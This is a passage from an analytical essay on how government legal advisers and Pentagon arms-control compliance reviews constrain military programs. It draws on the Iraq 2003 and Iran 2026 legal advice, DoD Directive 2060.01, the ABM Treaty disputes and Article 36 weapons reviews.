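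The strength of the rules predicts the wrong order of collapse, since the clearest of the three collapsed first. Military culture is a better predictor. Germany's submarine arm had prepared for a war on trade, and Germany soon dropped the restrictions on submarine warfare. The Royal Navy, which thought of naval war mainly as a contest between surface fleets, moved more slowly. Britain was readier than Germany to begin a strategic bombing campaign. Its Bomber Command believed in winning wars by bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force gave more weight to supporting the army. Neither country's army had built its way of fighting around gas.

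Legro's sample is small, with three kinds of warfare in a single war, and some of his judgments are debatable. The German air force bombed Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in 1940, so it counts as restrained only if those attacks are treated as support for ground troops. The chemical case also fits other explanations. When Churchill asked his chiefs of staff in July 1944 to examine gas attacks on Germany, they advised against it, but they may have done so from fear of retaliation, from professional distaste or because gas had become unacceptable. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald argue that deterrence alone cannot explain why states have refrained from using chemical and nuclear weapons, and that norms must be part of the explanation. If so, the norm against gas may have helped to form the military culture that Legro credits. Submarines and bombing are therefore better tests of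 his theory, and it holds up fairly well there, though he did not conclude that international norms are irrelevant.

However good its procedures, an arms control office in 1939 would have found it easy to uphold the ban on gas and very hard to uphold the limits on German submarine warfare, because commanders wanted to use submarines more than gas. One refusal of a weapon that the generals badly wanted is therefore better evidence of a modern office's influence than a hundred approvals.

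### Four conditions for a working office

Taken together, these works suggest four conditions for an office that could constrain a security establishment, though none of them offers such a list. The first is access, which follows from the sceptics' point about secret programs. The second is authority, which is at issue in both the choice between offices and Katyal's proposed adjudicator. The third and fourth are protection and competence, which Katyal covers in his case for career officials. Legro's findings suggest that an office could meet all four conditions and still lose to a determined service.

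| Condition | Definition | A test for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The office learns of an activity, secret or not, before the government commits itself to it. | Do the rules require program managers to notify the office before a test or purchase, and is a reviewer cleared for every secret program? |
| Authority | The activity cannot lawfully go ahead over the office's objection unless a named senior official overrules it in writing. | Does a rule require the office's signature, and is there a known case in which it stopped or changed something? |
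| Protection | Staff can give an unwelcome answer without losing their jobs, budget or prospects. | Who can dismiss the head of the office, and what happened to the last people who objected? |
| Competence | Staff know the treaty and the technology well enough to spot a problem that the program has not pointed out. | Has the office hired people who have worked on such systems, and has it ever found a problem that nobody reported? |

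Defenders and sceptics disagree over whether a leader will let an office see what he most wants to hide. Defenders such as Chayes would expect a large program to involve so many agencies that somebody asks about the treaty. Sceptics expect the leader to withhold what matters and show the office the rest. People who emphasise design think a rule placing a reviewer on every access list could solve the problem, provided someone outside the program checks the lists. The best evidence would come from secret programs that later became public, if the files show who knew about them and when. Delegation can also reduce access. In *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo* (2024), Ingber notes that President Trump gave more power to lower-level officials and military officers, and an office attached to the minister may never hear about decisions made at that level.

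One question about authority is whether a formal power to refuse adds anything to good advice. If Fisher and Chayes are right, advice should often be enough, because few officials want to argue openly for a violation. Katyal's approach implies that offices whose signature is required should win more often than offices that can only comment. A sceptic would expect no difference once the security establishment cares about the outcome. Researchers could therefore compare the two kinds of office in disputes over weapons that a military service wanted, because disputes that nobody much minded losing would tell them little.

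A good way to test whether job protection matters is to look at what happens after a leader replaces an official who objected. If the successor studies the same treaty and gives the same answer, the legal profession is doing what Nuñez-Mietz says it does, and job security matters less than it seems. If the answer changes with the person, the sceptics have a point. Testing the design argument also requires comparing officials whom a leader can dismiss at will with those he can't. If design matters, the protected officials' advice should be steadier.

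Competence is the condition most likely to work against the others. The people who understand a new weapon best have often come from the laboratories that build such weapons, and they may want to go back. A sceptic would expect them to share the laboratory's outlook and approve what it sends them. If Chayes's argument from routine is right, a less expert official with a good checklist might do nearly as well, at least for familiar activities, but with a new technology perhaps only an expert would know what to ask. If technically skilled offices regularly catch problems that program managers left out of their paperwork, expertise is helping. If they mostly approve requests faster, their expertise may be helping the laboratory more than it helps treaty compliance.

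## Foreign-ministry lawyers: what they do and when ministers follow them

Foreign-ministry lawyers meet some of the four conditions much better than others. They know international law better than almost anyone else in the government, and they see most of what their ministry plans to do. But a minister is usually free to ignore their advice, so their record is a good test of what an office can achieve without formal authority.

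### The daily work

Bethlehem (2012), in *The Secret Life of International Law*, recalls that as chief legal adviser at Britain's Foreign Office from 2006 he had about 40 lawyers in an organisation of 14,000. While previously running a research centre at Cambridge, he had felt that international lawyers owned international relations. At the Foreign Office, the lawyers did not lead on most things, although colleagues consulted them on virtually everything.

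Most of the lawyers' work is reviewing drafts written by other officials. A policy desk sends them a speech, a cable instructing an embassy or a paragraph for a Security Council resolution, and asks whether anything in it is legally wrong. A single word can matter. A minister who calls a territory "occupied" has taken a position on which rules apply there, and other governments will quote it back to him.

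The lawyers are also among the few people who see several desks' work at once. Bethlehem describes policy teams as "stove-piped", each handling one region or theme. If the Africa desk wants the Security Council to suspend an International Criminal Court investigation in Kenya, for example, the reading of the court's statute that Britain adopts will also apply to Libya. A different desk handles Libya, and the Africa desk has no particular reason to think about it.

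Policy officials don't always notice that they have a legal problem. Lammers (2009), in *The Role of the Legal Adviser of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, explains how the Dutch office, which he headed from 1999 to 2006, tried to address this. Its lawyers followed the news and the ministry's correspondence with its embassies, and he sat in on the ministry directors' regular meetings so that he could interrupt. This gives the lawyers better access than waiting for officials to come forward, but mainly within their own ministry, so they could still know nothing about a project elsewhere, such as a gas drone in an air force laboratory.

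Much of the rest is negotiation. In *The Perspective of a Foreign Ministry Legal Adviser*, Wood (2003) describes nearly 33 years at the Foreign Office, including three weeks confined to an American air base near Dayton, Ohio. He also mentions a good deal of "damage limitation", which he defines as "sitting firmly on silly ideas". In *Twenty-First-Century International Lawmaking*, Koh (2012) says that nearly every question he was asked in public as the State Department's legal adviser was about armed conflict, which took up less than half of his time. His lawyers had worked on New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, from the negotiation of its wording through Senate approval. Lawyers who have worked on a treaty in this way know which ambiguities the negotiators left in on purpose.

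### British, American and Dutch models

| | Britain | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | About 50 in London in 2014, plus nine abroad | 196 | 12 in 2009, for international law only |
| Background | Qualified barristers and solicitors, most with outside experience | Civil servants, typically from outside government or other agencies | Specialists, often from universities and law firms |
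| Chief | A senior official | The president appoints, the Senate confirms | A specialist who stays on when ministers change |
| Reporting line | The ministry's top civil servant | The secretary of state | Heads a department within the legal directorate |

The British and American entries come from the Council of Europe's *Replies by States to the revised questionnaire* (2019), and the Dutch ones from Lammers. The State Department has enough lawyers to give each regional bureau its own legal team and to have another team for arms control. Britain attaches its lawyers to "client" departments but expects them to change teams during their careers. Some Dutch policy departments have their own lawyers for routine questions but must consult the legal adviser's office when a question becomes complex.

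A specialist who stays for decades is harder to replace with someone more agreeable. The United States gives up some of that protection by appointing its chief legal adviser politically, in return for someone the administration trusts. In Germany, at least in the mid-2000s, the head of the legal department was an ordinary diplomat on a posting of a few years, rather than a long-serving specialist or a political appointee. One of them later became ambassador to the Vatican. Such a diplomat may understand his colleagues well, but he will also need their goodwill for his next job.

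### What an adviser can do about a bad idea

The most ordinary tool is clearance. Britain's Foreign Office must clear every treaty the country enters into, with a few exceptions such as double taxation agreements. In principle, the Dutch office reviews every international agreement before the Netherlands joins. It also reads the informal memoranda that other ministries sign with foreign counterparts, to make sure they don't accidentally include wording that looks binding.

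In the United States, officials need authority from the secretary of state, or someone acting for the secretary, before they negotiate or sign an international agreement. This requirement is known as the Circular 175 procedure, after a 1955 State Department circular. Officials request authority in a memo that the department's lawyers must clear, and the lawyers attach their own memo on the agreement's legal basis. Diplomats should therefore learn of any legal obstacle to a commitment before they make it. The procedure covers only the making of agreements, so officials don't need Circular 175 authority to break one.

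When a government is considering breaking its obligations, the adviser has to rely on persuasion. She can put her view in writing, so that a minister who goes ahead can't later claim that nobody warned him. She can ask to see him in person, which Bethlehem says he was always able to do. She can also resign, but if she often threatens to, she will probably lose the minister's trust well before she leaves.

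A good adviser usually tries to offer an alternative first. Lammers gives the example of a government that wants foreign ships to pollute less. Under international law, the government may be unable to impose the rules it wants on those ships at sea, but it can require the same conduct as a condition of entering its ports.

Advisers disagree about how hard to push ministers. Wood quotes his predecessor Franklin Berman, who thought that a government legal adviser's main role was to "make" the government comply. Berman put the word in inverted commas because an adviser can almost never compel anyone, but he expected her to use persuasion to get the right result. Lammers is more cautious and thinks the office should describe the law as objectively as it can and leave the decision to the minister. In his view, a lawyer who presents a policy preference as law is abusing the position. Caution is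 also practical, because few others in the room can check what the lawyer says. Bethlehem calls the law "a bit of a black box" to everyone else, and colleagues who suspected him of presenting his own politics as law would have had good reason to stop listening.

### When ministers listen

In *The Role of Legal Advisers in Ensuring that Foreign Policy Conforms to International Legal Standards*, Cassese (1992) and a team of researchers asked present and former foreign ministers and their chief legal advisers when ministers heed legal advice. He treats international law itself as one influence on how far ministers heed advice, and he also looks at how advisers influence the development of the law. He ends with proposals for giving law a larger role in foreign policy. Interviews like these have a weakness, since few foreign ministers will admit to having ignored the law and few advisers like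 to say that their advice was ignored, but hearing both accounts at least lets a researcher see where they conflict.

According to Lammers, Dutch ministers normally followed legal advice, even when they hadn't asked for it, but not always when the political stakes were high. In October 1998, as NATO considered attacking Yugoslavia over Kosovo, he advised that an attack would be lawful only with a new Security Council decision. He had heard that the Americans had a good legal argument and suggested asking their embassy what it was. The minister replied that this didn't seem useful. NATO began bombing the following March, with broad support in the Dutch parliament.

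The Dutch lawyers had no more success over Iraq. In March 2003 officials asked them for arguments in favor of supporting the American and British invasion. They wrote a memo that gave the arguments and then explained why they doubted them. After the invasion had begun, they wrote a much fuller memo concluding that it was unlawful. The ministry's top civil servant didn't pass this one on to the minister, but returned it to the lawyers with thanks and asked them to store it well in the archives "for the next generation".

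The advice was leaked to a newspaper in 2009. The government set up an inquiry, which concluded in 2010 that the invasion had lacked an adequate mandate in international law. Lammers's office had the job security that Katyal recommends and had used it to give an unwelcome answer, but it had no way to get that answer past a senior official who didn't want the minister to read it.

Courts seem to help legal advisers get their advice followed. Dutch judges apply many treaties directly, and Lammers thinks the prospect of losing in a Dutch court may impress policy officials more than an unlikely case before the International Court of Justice. But wars and weapons programs are the policies governments are least likely to have to defend in court.

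### Iraq in London

British lawyers faced the same question as the Dutch, but their government was going to take part in the invasion. In November 2002 the Security Council had adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm but didn't expressly authorise war. Supporters of an invasion relied on the "revival" argument, that a serious Iraqi breach would restore the permission to use force that the Council had given in 1990, when Iraq occupied Kuwait. The lawyers disagreed about whether the Council itself had to decide that such a breach had occurred.

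Wood, by then the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, told foreign secretary Jack Straw on 24 January 2003 that Britain could not lawfully use force without a further Council decision, and that doing so would amount to the crime of aggression. Straw wrote back that he noted the advice but did not accept it. He thought the law was more uncertain than Wood allowed, and recalled that as home secretary he had sometimes gone ahead against legal advice and won in court. Wood told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), the official investigation under John Chilcot, that this was probably the only time a minister had rejected his advice in that way. His deputy, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, and the other Foreign Office lawyers working on Iraq shared his view of the law.

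Straw could reject his legal advisers' unanimous view because their advice was not final. The government's principal legal adviser is the Attorney General, a politician appointed by the prime minister, and in 2003 this was Peter Goldsmith. The Foreign Office had sent him formal instructions in December 2002. The Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary* records that these instructions made clear he should not answer immediately. In a draft in January he agreed with Wood that a further Council decision was necessary. In February he met American government lawyers, who argued the opposite. On 7 March he advised that a second resolution was the safest course but that one could make a reasonable case without it, and on 13 March he concluded that the "better view" was that force would be lawful.

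The last step came partly because Admiral Michael Boyce, the head of the armed forces, pressed for a plain assurance that his people would be acting lawfully. A "reasonable case" was not enough for him. Fisher predicted this kind of trouble, but it ended once the right official had signed.

Goldsmith's opinion still depended on there being strong evidence that Iraq had failed to cooperate. His office wrote to ask his client, Prime Minister Tony Blair, to confirm this. Blair did so the next day, in effect certifying the fact that made his own plan legal. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the legal basis for military action*, it is unclear what grounds he relied on. The letters don't mention the views of the international weapons inspectors, which Goldsmith had described a week earlier as highly significant.

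From then on the lawyers worked on presentation. One of them, Iain Macleod, told the Iraq Inquiry that he agreed with Wood that the team was in advocacy mode, because they already knew the Attorney's view and had to work out how to present it. Wilmshurst resigned instead. Her letter had no effect on the invasion, which began two days later, but it became public in 2005 and revealed that Goldsmith had changed his mind. Chilcot's inquiry took no position on whether the war was legal, but according to Scottish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry*, Chilcot said the circumstances in which the government decided it had a legal basis were "far from satisfactory".

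### Iran, 2025 and 2026

A more recent British case seems to have gone the other way. In June 2025, while Israel and Iran were at war, newspapers reported that the Attorney General, Richard Hermer, had warned that British involvement might be illegal. Policy Exchange, a think tank, criticised his approach as "maximalist" in *The Attorney General, the Iran-Israel war, and the future of Diego Garcia* (2025), and feared that it would lead Britain to obstruct American operations from Diego Garcia, a joint base in the Indian Ocean.

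Early in 2026 the Americans asked for the permission they need to use British bases against Iran, and the government refused. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* (2026) cites press reports that it did so on Hermer's advice, out of concern that Britain could become complicit in a wrongful act. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and Britain took no part.

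Iran responded with missiles and drones, some of which hit airports and hotels in Gulf states. On 1 March Keir Starmer, then prime minister, let the Americans use British bases for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles before launch. The government published a summary of its legal reasoning, which relied on the right to defend allies who ask for help. On 20 March it extended the permission to cover strikes on sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz (House of Commons Library, *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*, 2026).

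If the reports are right, legal advice kept Britain out of the first strikes and then set the terms on which it helped with later ones. It is less clear how much those terms restrained anyone. Just Security points out that American forces use the same bases, commanders and intelligence for defensive and offensive missions, and that a strike on a missile depot may serve both purposes. Britain may not know enough about what the aircraft are doing to enforce the terms. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote to Hermer on 23 March to ask what safeguards the government had. The terms themselves may also be too loose. The University of Birmingham's *UK Government's legal position on UK's involvement in the Iran crisis* objects that they cover facilities that "were involved" in earlier launches, which in its view goes beyond self-defence.

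It is also unclear whether the law was the reason for the refusal. Starmer may have had political reasons for staying out of the war, in which case the advice gave him a respectable way to decline. He had been a human rights barrister, and he had chosen Hermer, a former colleague, as Attorney General. A different Attorney might have given different advice. Rozenberg reports in *UK will defend its allies* that David Wolfson, Hermer's opposition counterpart, rejected the claim that international law required Britain to hold back.

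Hermer's advice remains secret. When a member of parliament asked in February whether he had advised on the use of the bases, Reeves, the government's second law officer, cited a convention against disclosing even whether such advice exists (*Iran*, 2026). Hermer gave the same answer in March to a question about dates (*Iran*, 2026).

### Advice without a veto

In both British cases, the prime minister needed a lawyer's approval, though no Foreign Office lawyer could veto the policy. Blair's government spent months obtaining an opinion it could use, and Starmer's government published the grounds for its change of position within a day of the first strikes. Legal advice delayed decisions and, in 2026, apparently narrowed one. But the Attorney General had authority over the law, and the specialists' unanimous opinion in 2003 had little effect once he disagreed with them.

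Bethlehem confirms from his experience as an insider that the successes of legal advice are hard to find. He says that many possible foreign-policy actions never happen, and that the law may be the reason for some of these cases. An adviser who talks a desk officer out of a bad idea over the telephone may leave no record.

A government's restraint can also mislead outsiders about what it believes the law requires. Bethlehem thinks a responsible adviser should warn ministers when a court might later read the law more strictly than they do, and ministers sometimes hold back because of such a warning, even though they don't believe the rule is binding.

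Publishing the advice would make it easier to study lawyers' influence, but it might also change what they are willing to write. The Dutch government withheld its Iraq memos for that reason, saying that confidentiality left its lawyers free to advise ministers properly. The argument has some merit, although the government also had an interest in withholding memos that told it that it was wrong. Older files could partly solve this problem. Britain normally releases government papers after about twenty years, so a historian could compare drafts from before and after the lawyers cleared them, including drafts on matters that never caused a scandal.

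## Can a required clearance change a weapons program? Arms control review at the Pentagon

An American program manager whose weapons test raises a treaty question is supposed to get clearance first from an official outside the program. This gives the Pentagon's arms control reviewers a compulsory step that British Foreign Office lawyers lacked in 2003, when the foreign secretary could note their advice on Iraq and proceed anyway. But the Pentagon official who grants clearance is also responsible for buying the weapons.

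### Who signs the clearance

The current rules are in Department of Defense Directive 2060.01, issued in June 2020. It makes the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, whose main job is buying and maintaining weapons, responsible for overseeing treaty compliance. The under secretary names a treaty manager for each arms control agreement, including prospective ones. Besides the compliance review group, the manager may chair an implementation working group, which coordinates how the agreement is carried out.

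Each service and defense agency also names in writing its own review manager for each agreement. The head of the service or agency must seek clearance, and must ask when in doubt.

Lawyers sit on the review group but do not chair it. The General Counsel's office interprets the agreement, but the treaty manager, who works for the acquisition side, sends the recommendation to the person who decides. Separate views go with the recommendation, so someone with doubts can reach that person. The Dutch lawyers could not do so when a senior official returned their Iraq memo for the archives. The service that wants the weapon can also submit its own view.

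No member of the group has a veto, and the directive has no rule for disagreements between the under secretary and the General Counsel. An under secretary would probably hesitate to certify a test that the department's chief lawyer had called a violation, at least because the file would contain both the certification and the lawyer's objection. Asking for a smaller test or a more favorable description of it would be easier. The directive doesn't require anyone to consult the State Department about individual clearances. The policy staff represent the Pentagon in meetings with other agencies, but a dispute over one test could be resolved without involving those agencies.

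The Navy puts the reviewer even closer to the program. Its 2018 instruction, written under an earlier Department of Defense directive, gives the lead on arms control compliance to the director of Strategic Systems Programs, the office responsible for the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The director or a deputy chairs the Navy's review board, and the office's own lawyers check the activities under review. These people are unlikely to misunderstand a missile treaty, but they are less independent when they review their own office's missiles.

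The Navy board has other members, however, including uniformed lawyers and the Navy's General Counsel. It must review proposed programs before Milestone A, an early decision point at which a program gets approval to develop its technology. An objection at that stage means changing a plan, whereas an objection five years later might mean scrapping a weapon that already has a factory and supporters in Congress.

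### A new dispenser for irritant gas

Suppose the air force laboratory wants to fit its gas drone with a larger dispenser, so that one aircraft can clear a compound. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars the use of riot control agents as a method of warfare, but American lawyers also work from an older text, Executive Order 11850, which President Ford signed in 1975. The order renounces the first use of these agents in war except in "defensive military modes to save lives", and requires the president's approval for such uses. Its examples include rescuing downed aircrews in remote areas and controlling rioting prisoners of war. Other parties to the Convention may consider some of those uses a method of warfare.

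The engineers can't avoid the question by describing the dispenser as ordinary hardware. The Department of the Air Force applies its arms control rules to laboratory research on any non-lethal agent that someone might interpret as a riot control agent. The review group for chemical and biological weapons also collects information every year on the services' chemical and biological defense programs and research. This gives the group a second chance to notice a project, but only if someone classifies the project as defensive research and reports it.

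The request then goes to the review group. The policy representative wonders how other governments in The Hague will view the dispenser. The Joint Staff representative reports that special operations forces would like to use it to clear tunnels. The lawyer from the General Counsel's office can defend using the gas to rescue a downed aircrew under the executive order, but not using it to drive enemy fighters into the open so that soldiers can shoot them. Everyone wants to know how much gas the dispenser holds, because one that can cover several acres is harder to describe as police equipment than one that can fill a prison corridor.

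The treaty manager might recommend clearing a small version for military police and for rescuing aircrews, with no trials against mock tunnels and a new review if the capacity grows. Special operations forces would add their disagreement in a separate view, and the under secretary would sign. (A military lawyer would check the dispenser against the law of war in a separate procedure.)

In this invented case, the review has made the dispenser smaller and eliminated one set of trials. It has also certified the laboratory's device, which would work just as well in a tunnel. Once the forces own the device, the restriction depends on commanders remembering what the device was for. Air Force units that witness the use of riot control agents as a method of warfare must report the place, time and effects to the arms control staff, but they can do so only after the gas has been used.

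### If the dispenser is secret

If the dispenser belongs to a special access program, the request goes to the officials who oversee secret programs, and the chairman of their senior review group coordinates with the compliance review group. The directive doesn't define that coordination, so it could mean a full briefing for every member or a conversation with the one member who already has access.

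This matters because each member of the ordinary group knows something different. If the chairman briefs only the treaty manager, the acquisition side hears about the dispenser but the lawyer doesn't. If he briefs a lawyer from the secret programs' own office, that lawyer may know classification well but know much less about what negotiators meant by "method of warfare". The right to send up a separate view is of little use to an office that doesn't know the program exists.

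The Navy's more detailed instruction replaces the usual treaty lawyers, for special access programs, with lawyers who handle cyber, information operations and intelligence. But it also requires the Navy's office for secret programs to include the arms control lead, or a senior representative, when a special programs review group discusses a treaty issue. This ensures that at least one person from the regular compliance system takes part, provided somebody inside the program has recognised the issue.

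The directive covers the Pentagon and its agencies, including the military intelligence agencies, but not the CIA or the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories. An irritant gas dispenser that the CIA developed for its own use would therefore not need the Pentagon's clearance.

### From the SALT agreements to the present directive

The Pentagon has had compliance rules for almost as long as there has been strategic arms control. The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* dates the start of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to November 1969. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against long-range missiles, and an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. By January 1973 the Pentagon had a directive on implementing both agreements.

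Arguments about compliance soon followed. Congress and the press had been discussing the issue for more than a year by January 1976, when the DoD SALT Task Force's *Compliance with the SALT Agreements* (1976) was circulating for comment. Letters to the armed services committees were to follow.

In 1992 the Department of Defense replaced the SALT directive with one that covered all arms control agreements. The new directive provided for compliance review groups and already included the rule that anyone in doubt must ask. The department issued another version in January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration, and the current one in 2020.

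| | 1992 | 2001 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for all activities | "Fully compliant" with arms control agreements | The same | "Fully consistent with U.S. obligations" under them |
| General Counsel | Has responsibility for legal interpretation | Is responsible for legal interpretation | Provides legal interpretations |
| Service whose activity is under review | Gives advice on request | Has a right to put its views to the group | Sends a representative to put its views |
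| Separate views | No provision | Go up with the recommendation | Go up with the recommendation |
| Special access programs | No separate route | Through the senior review group for secret programs | The same |

The 2001 changes explicitly brought secret programs into the system, but through the officials who guard them. They also formally provided for dissent, but this mainly benefited the services under review. The 2020 wording on the General Counsel sounds weaker than the earlier versions, although it may only be tidier drafting, since the directive assigns legal interpretation to no other office.

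Koh's argument that compliance becomes standard procedure holds up fairly well here. The rule about doubt has lasted through six presidents, several of whom disliked particular treaties. The Air Force still cited the 2020 directive as its authority in March 2026, so apparently nothing had replaced it.

### Missile defense and the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. President Reagan wanted a defense in space, so the treaty's survival can't be explained the way some rules' can, by the fact that they never restrict what anyone wants to do.

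The traditional, narrow reading of the ABM Treaty applied its ban on space-based defenses to every technology. In 1985, the Reagan administration adopted a broad reading that exempted the development and testing of systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* describes Defense and State Department lawyers as having "strained" to reach this result. Reagan said that officials had come to see the narrow reading as a possible obstacle as his missile defense program progressed. Some of the treaty's American negotiators attacked the new interpretation, and the National Security Archive thinks they destroyed its intellectual respectability. The broad reading still remained official policy until the Clinton administration restored the narrow one.

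This case fits poorly with Nuñez-Mietz's expectation that the legal profession will rule out untenable readings. The profession objected loudly, but the broad reading survived for about eight years. Even so, the program did not do everything the broad reading allowed. In October 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the program would keep to the narrow reading for the time being, and from late 1987 Congress withheld money for tests that went beyond that reading.

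In practice, the work was to fit experiments within the treaty's definitions. The treaty restricted ABM "components", so program officials could design a device to be less than a component, or describe it that way. In the mid-1980s they told Congress that an infrared sensor on a Boeing 767 would comply because its limitations would prevent it from substituting for a component. Outsiders had little means of telling whether the treaty had led to a weaker sensor or the lawyers had found a good description for the one the engineers were going to build anyway. In 2000, according to press reports, Clinton's lawyers advised that work could start on a missile defense radar site in Alaska without violating the treaty, because the breach would come only at a later stage of construction. Clinton left the decision to his successor.

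The clearest public case of the Pentagon giving up part of a test came on 25 October 2001, when Donald Rumsfeld, that successor's secretary of defense, announced that it had dropped plans to use certain radars. According to the text published by the Acronym Institute, a ship's Aegis radar was to track both the target and the interceptor in one test, and another was to track a Titan II rocket launching a satellite. A radar at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was also to track the target. The treaty banned sea-based components and limited the land-based radars that testers could use.

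Rumsfeld wanted to get rid of the treaty, but in a briefing that the Carnegie Endowment (2001) reproduced, he mentioned three or four cases in which officials had asked him what to do and he had told them not to violate it. He had not wanted to leave the United States in a position where "a small cluster of lawyers could argue that ..." The prospect of that argument was apparently enough to restrain him, much as Chayes would have predicted, though he didn't concede that the lawyers would have been right.

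The Pentagon gave up less than it seemed to. Boese, in *Pentagon Puts Off Missile Defense Testing, Citing ABM Treaty*, notes that it had already postponed the main test for technical reasons. Planners had added the radars after scheduling the tests, and an earlier Pentagon report had found the Aegis radar incapable of supporting a defense against long-range missiles. A spokesman said the testers wanted to "see what the radar can do". By Legro's standard, this is weak evidence of restraint, because the Pentagon had little need for the radars.

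Two senior defense officials had said in July that missile defense planners had instructions to ignore ABM compliance concerns. The directive required clearance before a test, so designing a test without regard to the treaty didn't necessarily violate the directive. But it meant that the reviewers would see the project only after money had been spent and a launch date set. Public accounts credit Rumsfeld with the decision to stop and don't establish what the compliance review group had recommended.

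Rumsfeld may also have had a political reason for announcing the postponement when he did. Presidents Bush and Putin had just met and were about to meet again. Boese reads the announcement as both a gesture of goodwill to Russia and a way to show that the treaty was already hampering the tests. Rumsfeld said the program had now "bumped up against" the treaty, and that this should push the presidents to act. The Pentagon did not postpone two other activities that its deputy secretary had identified as possible problems, an intercept test in February and construction in Alaska in the spring.

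Congress had trouble learning what the Pentagon's reviewers thought. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, describes his attempts in the Arms Control Association's *A Debate Deferred*. In June the general in charge of missile defense told the committee that, as far as he knew, nothing planned for the next fiscal year would violate the treaty. Two weeks later Rumsfeld said he didn't know. Levin wrote to him in early July to ask whether any planned activity would violate the treaty or cause the United States to withdraw from it. Before Rumsfeld answered, his deputy testified that the tests would inevitably run into treaty limits, probably within months. Rumsfeld replied on 10 September that there were no plans to violate the treaty, but he did not address withdrawal.

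Levin's committee responded with a provision that required Congress to vote before the Pentagon could spend money on any activity the president found to conflict with the treaty. After the attacks of 11 September, supporters moved the provision to a separate bill to avoid a fight. The provision would have given a compliance finding an effect outside the executive branch, which the directive has never done.

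On 13 December 2001, Bush announced that the United States was lawfully leaving the ABM Treaty, which allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. In *Rumsfeld Says ABM Withdrawal Is Right Move* (2001), Rumsfeld welcomed the freedom to test. Reagan had made a similar exit in May 1986, when he stopped observing the limits in the SALT I Interim Agreement, which had expired, and SALT II, which the United States had never ratified. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* gives Soviet noncompliance as his main reason. In each case, the reviewers could hold program managers to the agreement only as long as the president wanted to keep it.

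On this record, the clearance system seems able to scale back or delay a test and to change how officials build or describe a device. Those effects matter because engineers learn from tests. In no public case did a review group permanently stop a major weapon that both the president and the armed forces wanted. Such a case could exist in classified files, or a program's managers might have dropped the weapon before anyone filed a request.

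### After New START

New START limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, capping each country at 1,550 warheads counted under its rules. It expired in early February 2026. The Air Force instruction of the following month gives both the 4th and the 5th as the expiry date. The instruction keeps its long chapter on the treaty "for information purposes" until an update appears.

The chapter shows how much routine work a treaty can create. Commanders had to count their heavy bombers and the stored first stages of Minuteman III missiles around the time of each twice-yearly data exchange with Russia. The command that runs the bombers also had to keep converted aircraft in their treaty configuration until New START expired, and could not even plan modifications without approval from the arms control staff. This is one of the plainer examples of a compliance office with authority over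 hardware. Now that the treaty has expired, the Air Force may still choose to keep the aircraft in that configuration, but New START no longer requires it to.

The Air Force still lists more than twenty agreements and commitments that apply to it. They include the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions, the Outer Space Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a 1988 agreement under which the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of strategic missile launches. Several of these require countries to share information rather than accept limits. Some of the work of the Air Force's arms control staff is to keep inspectors out. When civilian agencies propose nuclear sites for international inspection, the staff check whether any should be removed from the list to protect secret military work nearby.

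Some procedures have outlived their purpose. Orders for aircraft crossing Europe must still include warnings for crews about the Open Skies Treaty, which the United States left in 2020, and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, whose operation it suspended in 2023. Koh expected officials to keep following a procedure after they had forgotten the reasons for it, though he was presumably thinking of treaties still in force.

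One office at Pentagon headquarters manages the department's chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional treaties. The Department of Defense's *Threat Reduction and Arms Control* names an acting official as the office's head and does not list New START among its nuclear agreements. The office's stated mission includes strengthening nonproliferation agreements "to increase lethality and protect the Homeland". It reports through an assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence to the acquisition under secretary, who certifies treaty compliance. In February 2026 the under secretary also took over the agencies for arms sales and technology security, as the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2026) announced, and so now oversees more of the business that a treaty might restrict.

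The State Department has also reorganized, merging its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in July 2025. That month it dismissed more than 1,300 employees across the department, but that figure doesn't separate out those who worked on treaties. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told the Senate that the two bureaus had often been "at odds with each other" and were now aligned. As the under secretary in charge, he had also promised to reassess American participation in any agreement that constrained the United States. The merger may well save time, but Katyal wanted agencies to overlap because officials who disagree are more likely to expose each other's mistakes. Two bureaus under one assistant secretary have less reason to do that.

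## Do legal reviews of new weapons work, and can they review AI?

The laboratory's gas dispenser would also need a legal review, in which a military lawyer asks whether soldiers could ever lawfully use it in war. In most countries, the legal basis for this review is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

### What Article 36 requires

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state must consider every rule of international law that binds it, not only the law of war. Article 36 doesn't name a reviewer or require the state to publish the result. Buchan (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the reviewer can be a standing committee, a lone defense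 official, or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser, as long as the reviewer has the necessary legal expertise.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but Israel and the United States are not. President Reagan declined to send it to the Senate in 1987, partly because of how it treats irregular fighters. Both countries review their weapons anyway. American officials describe their reviews as policy and have said that they do not regard Article 36 as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel calls legal reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a duty.

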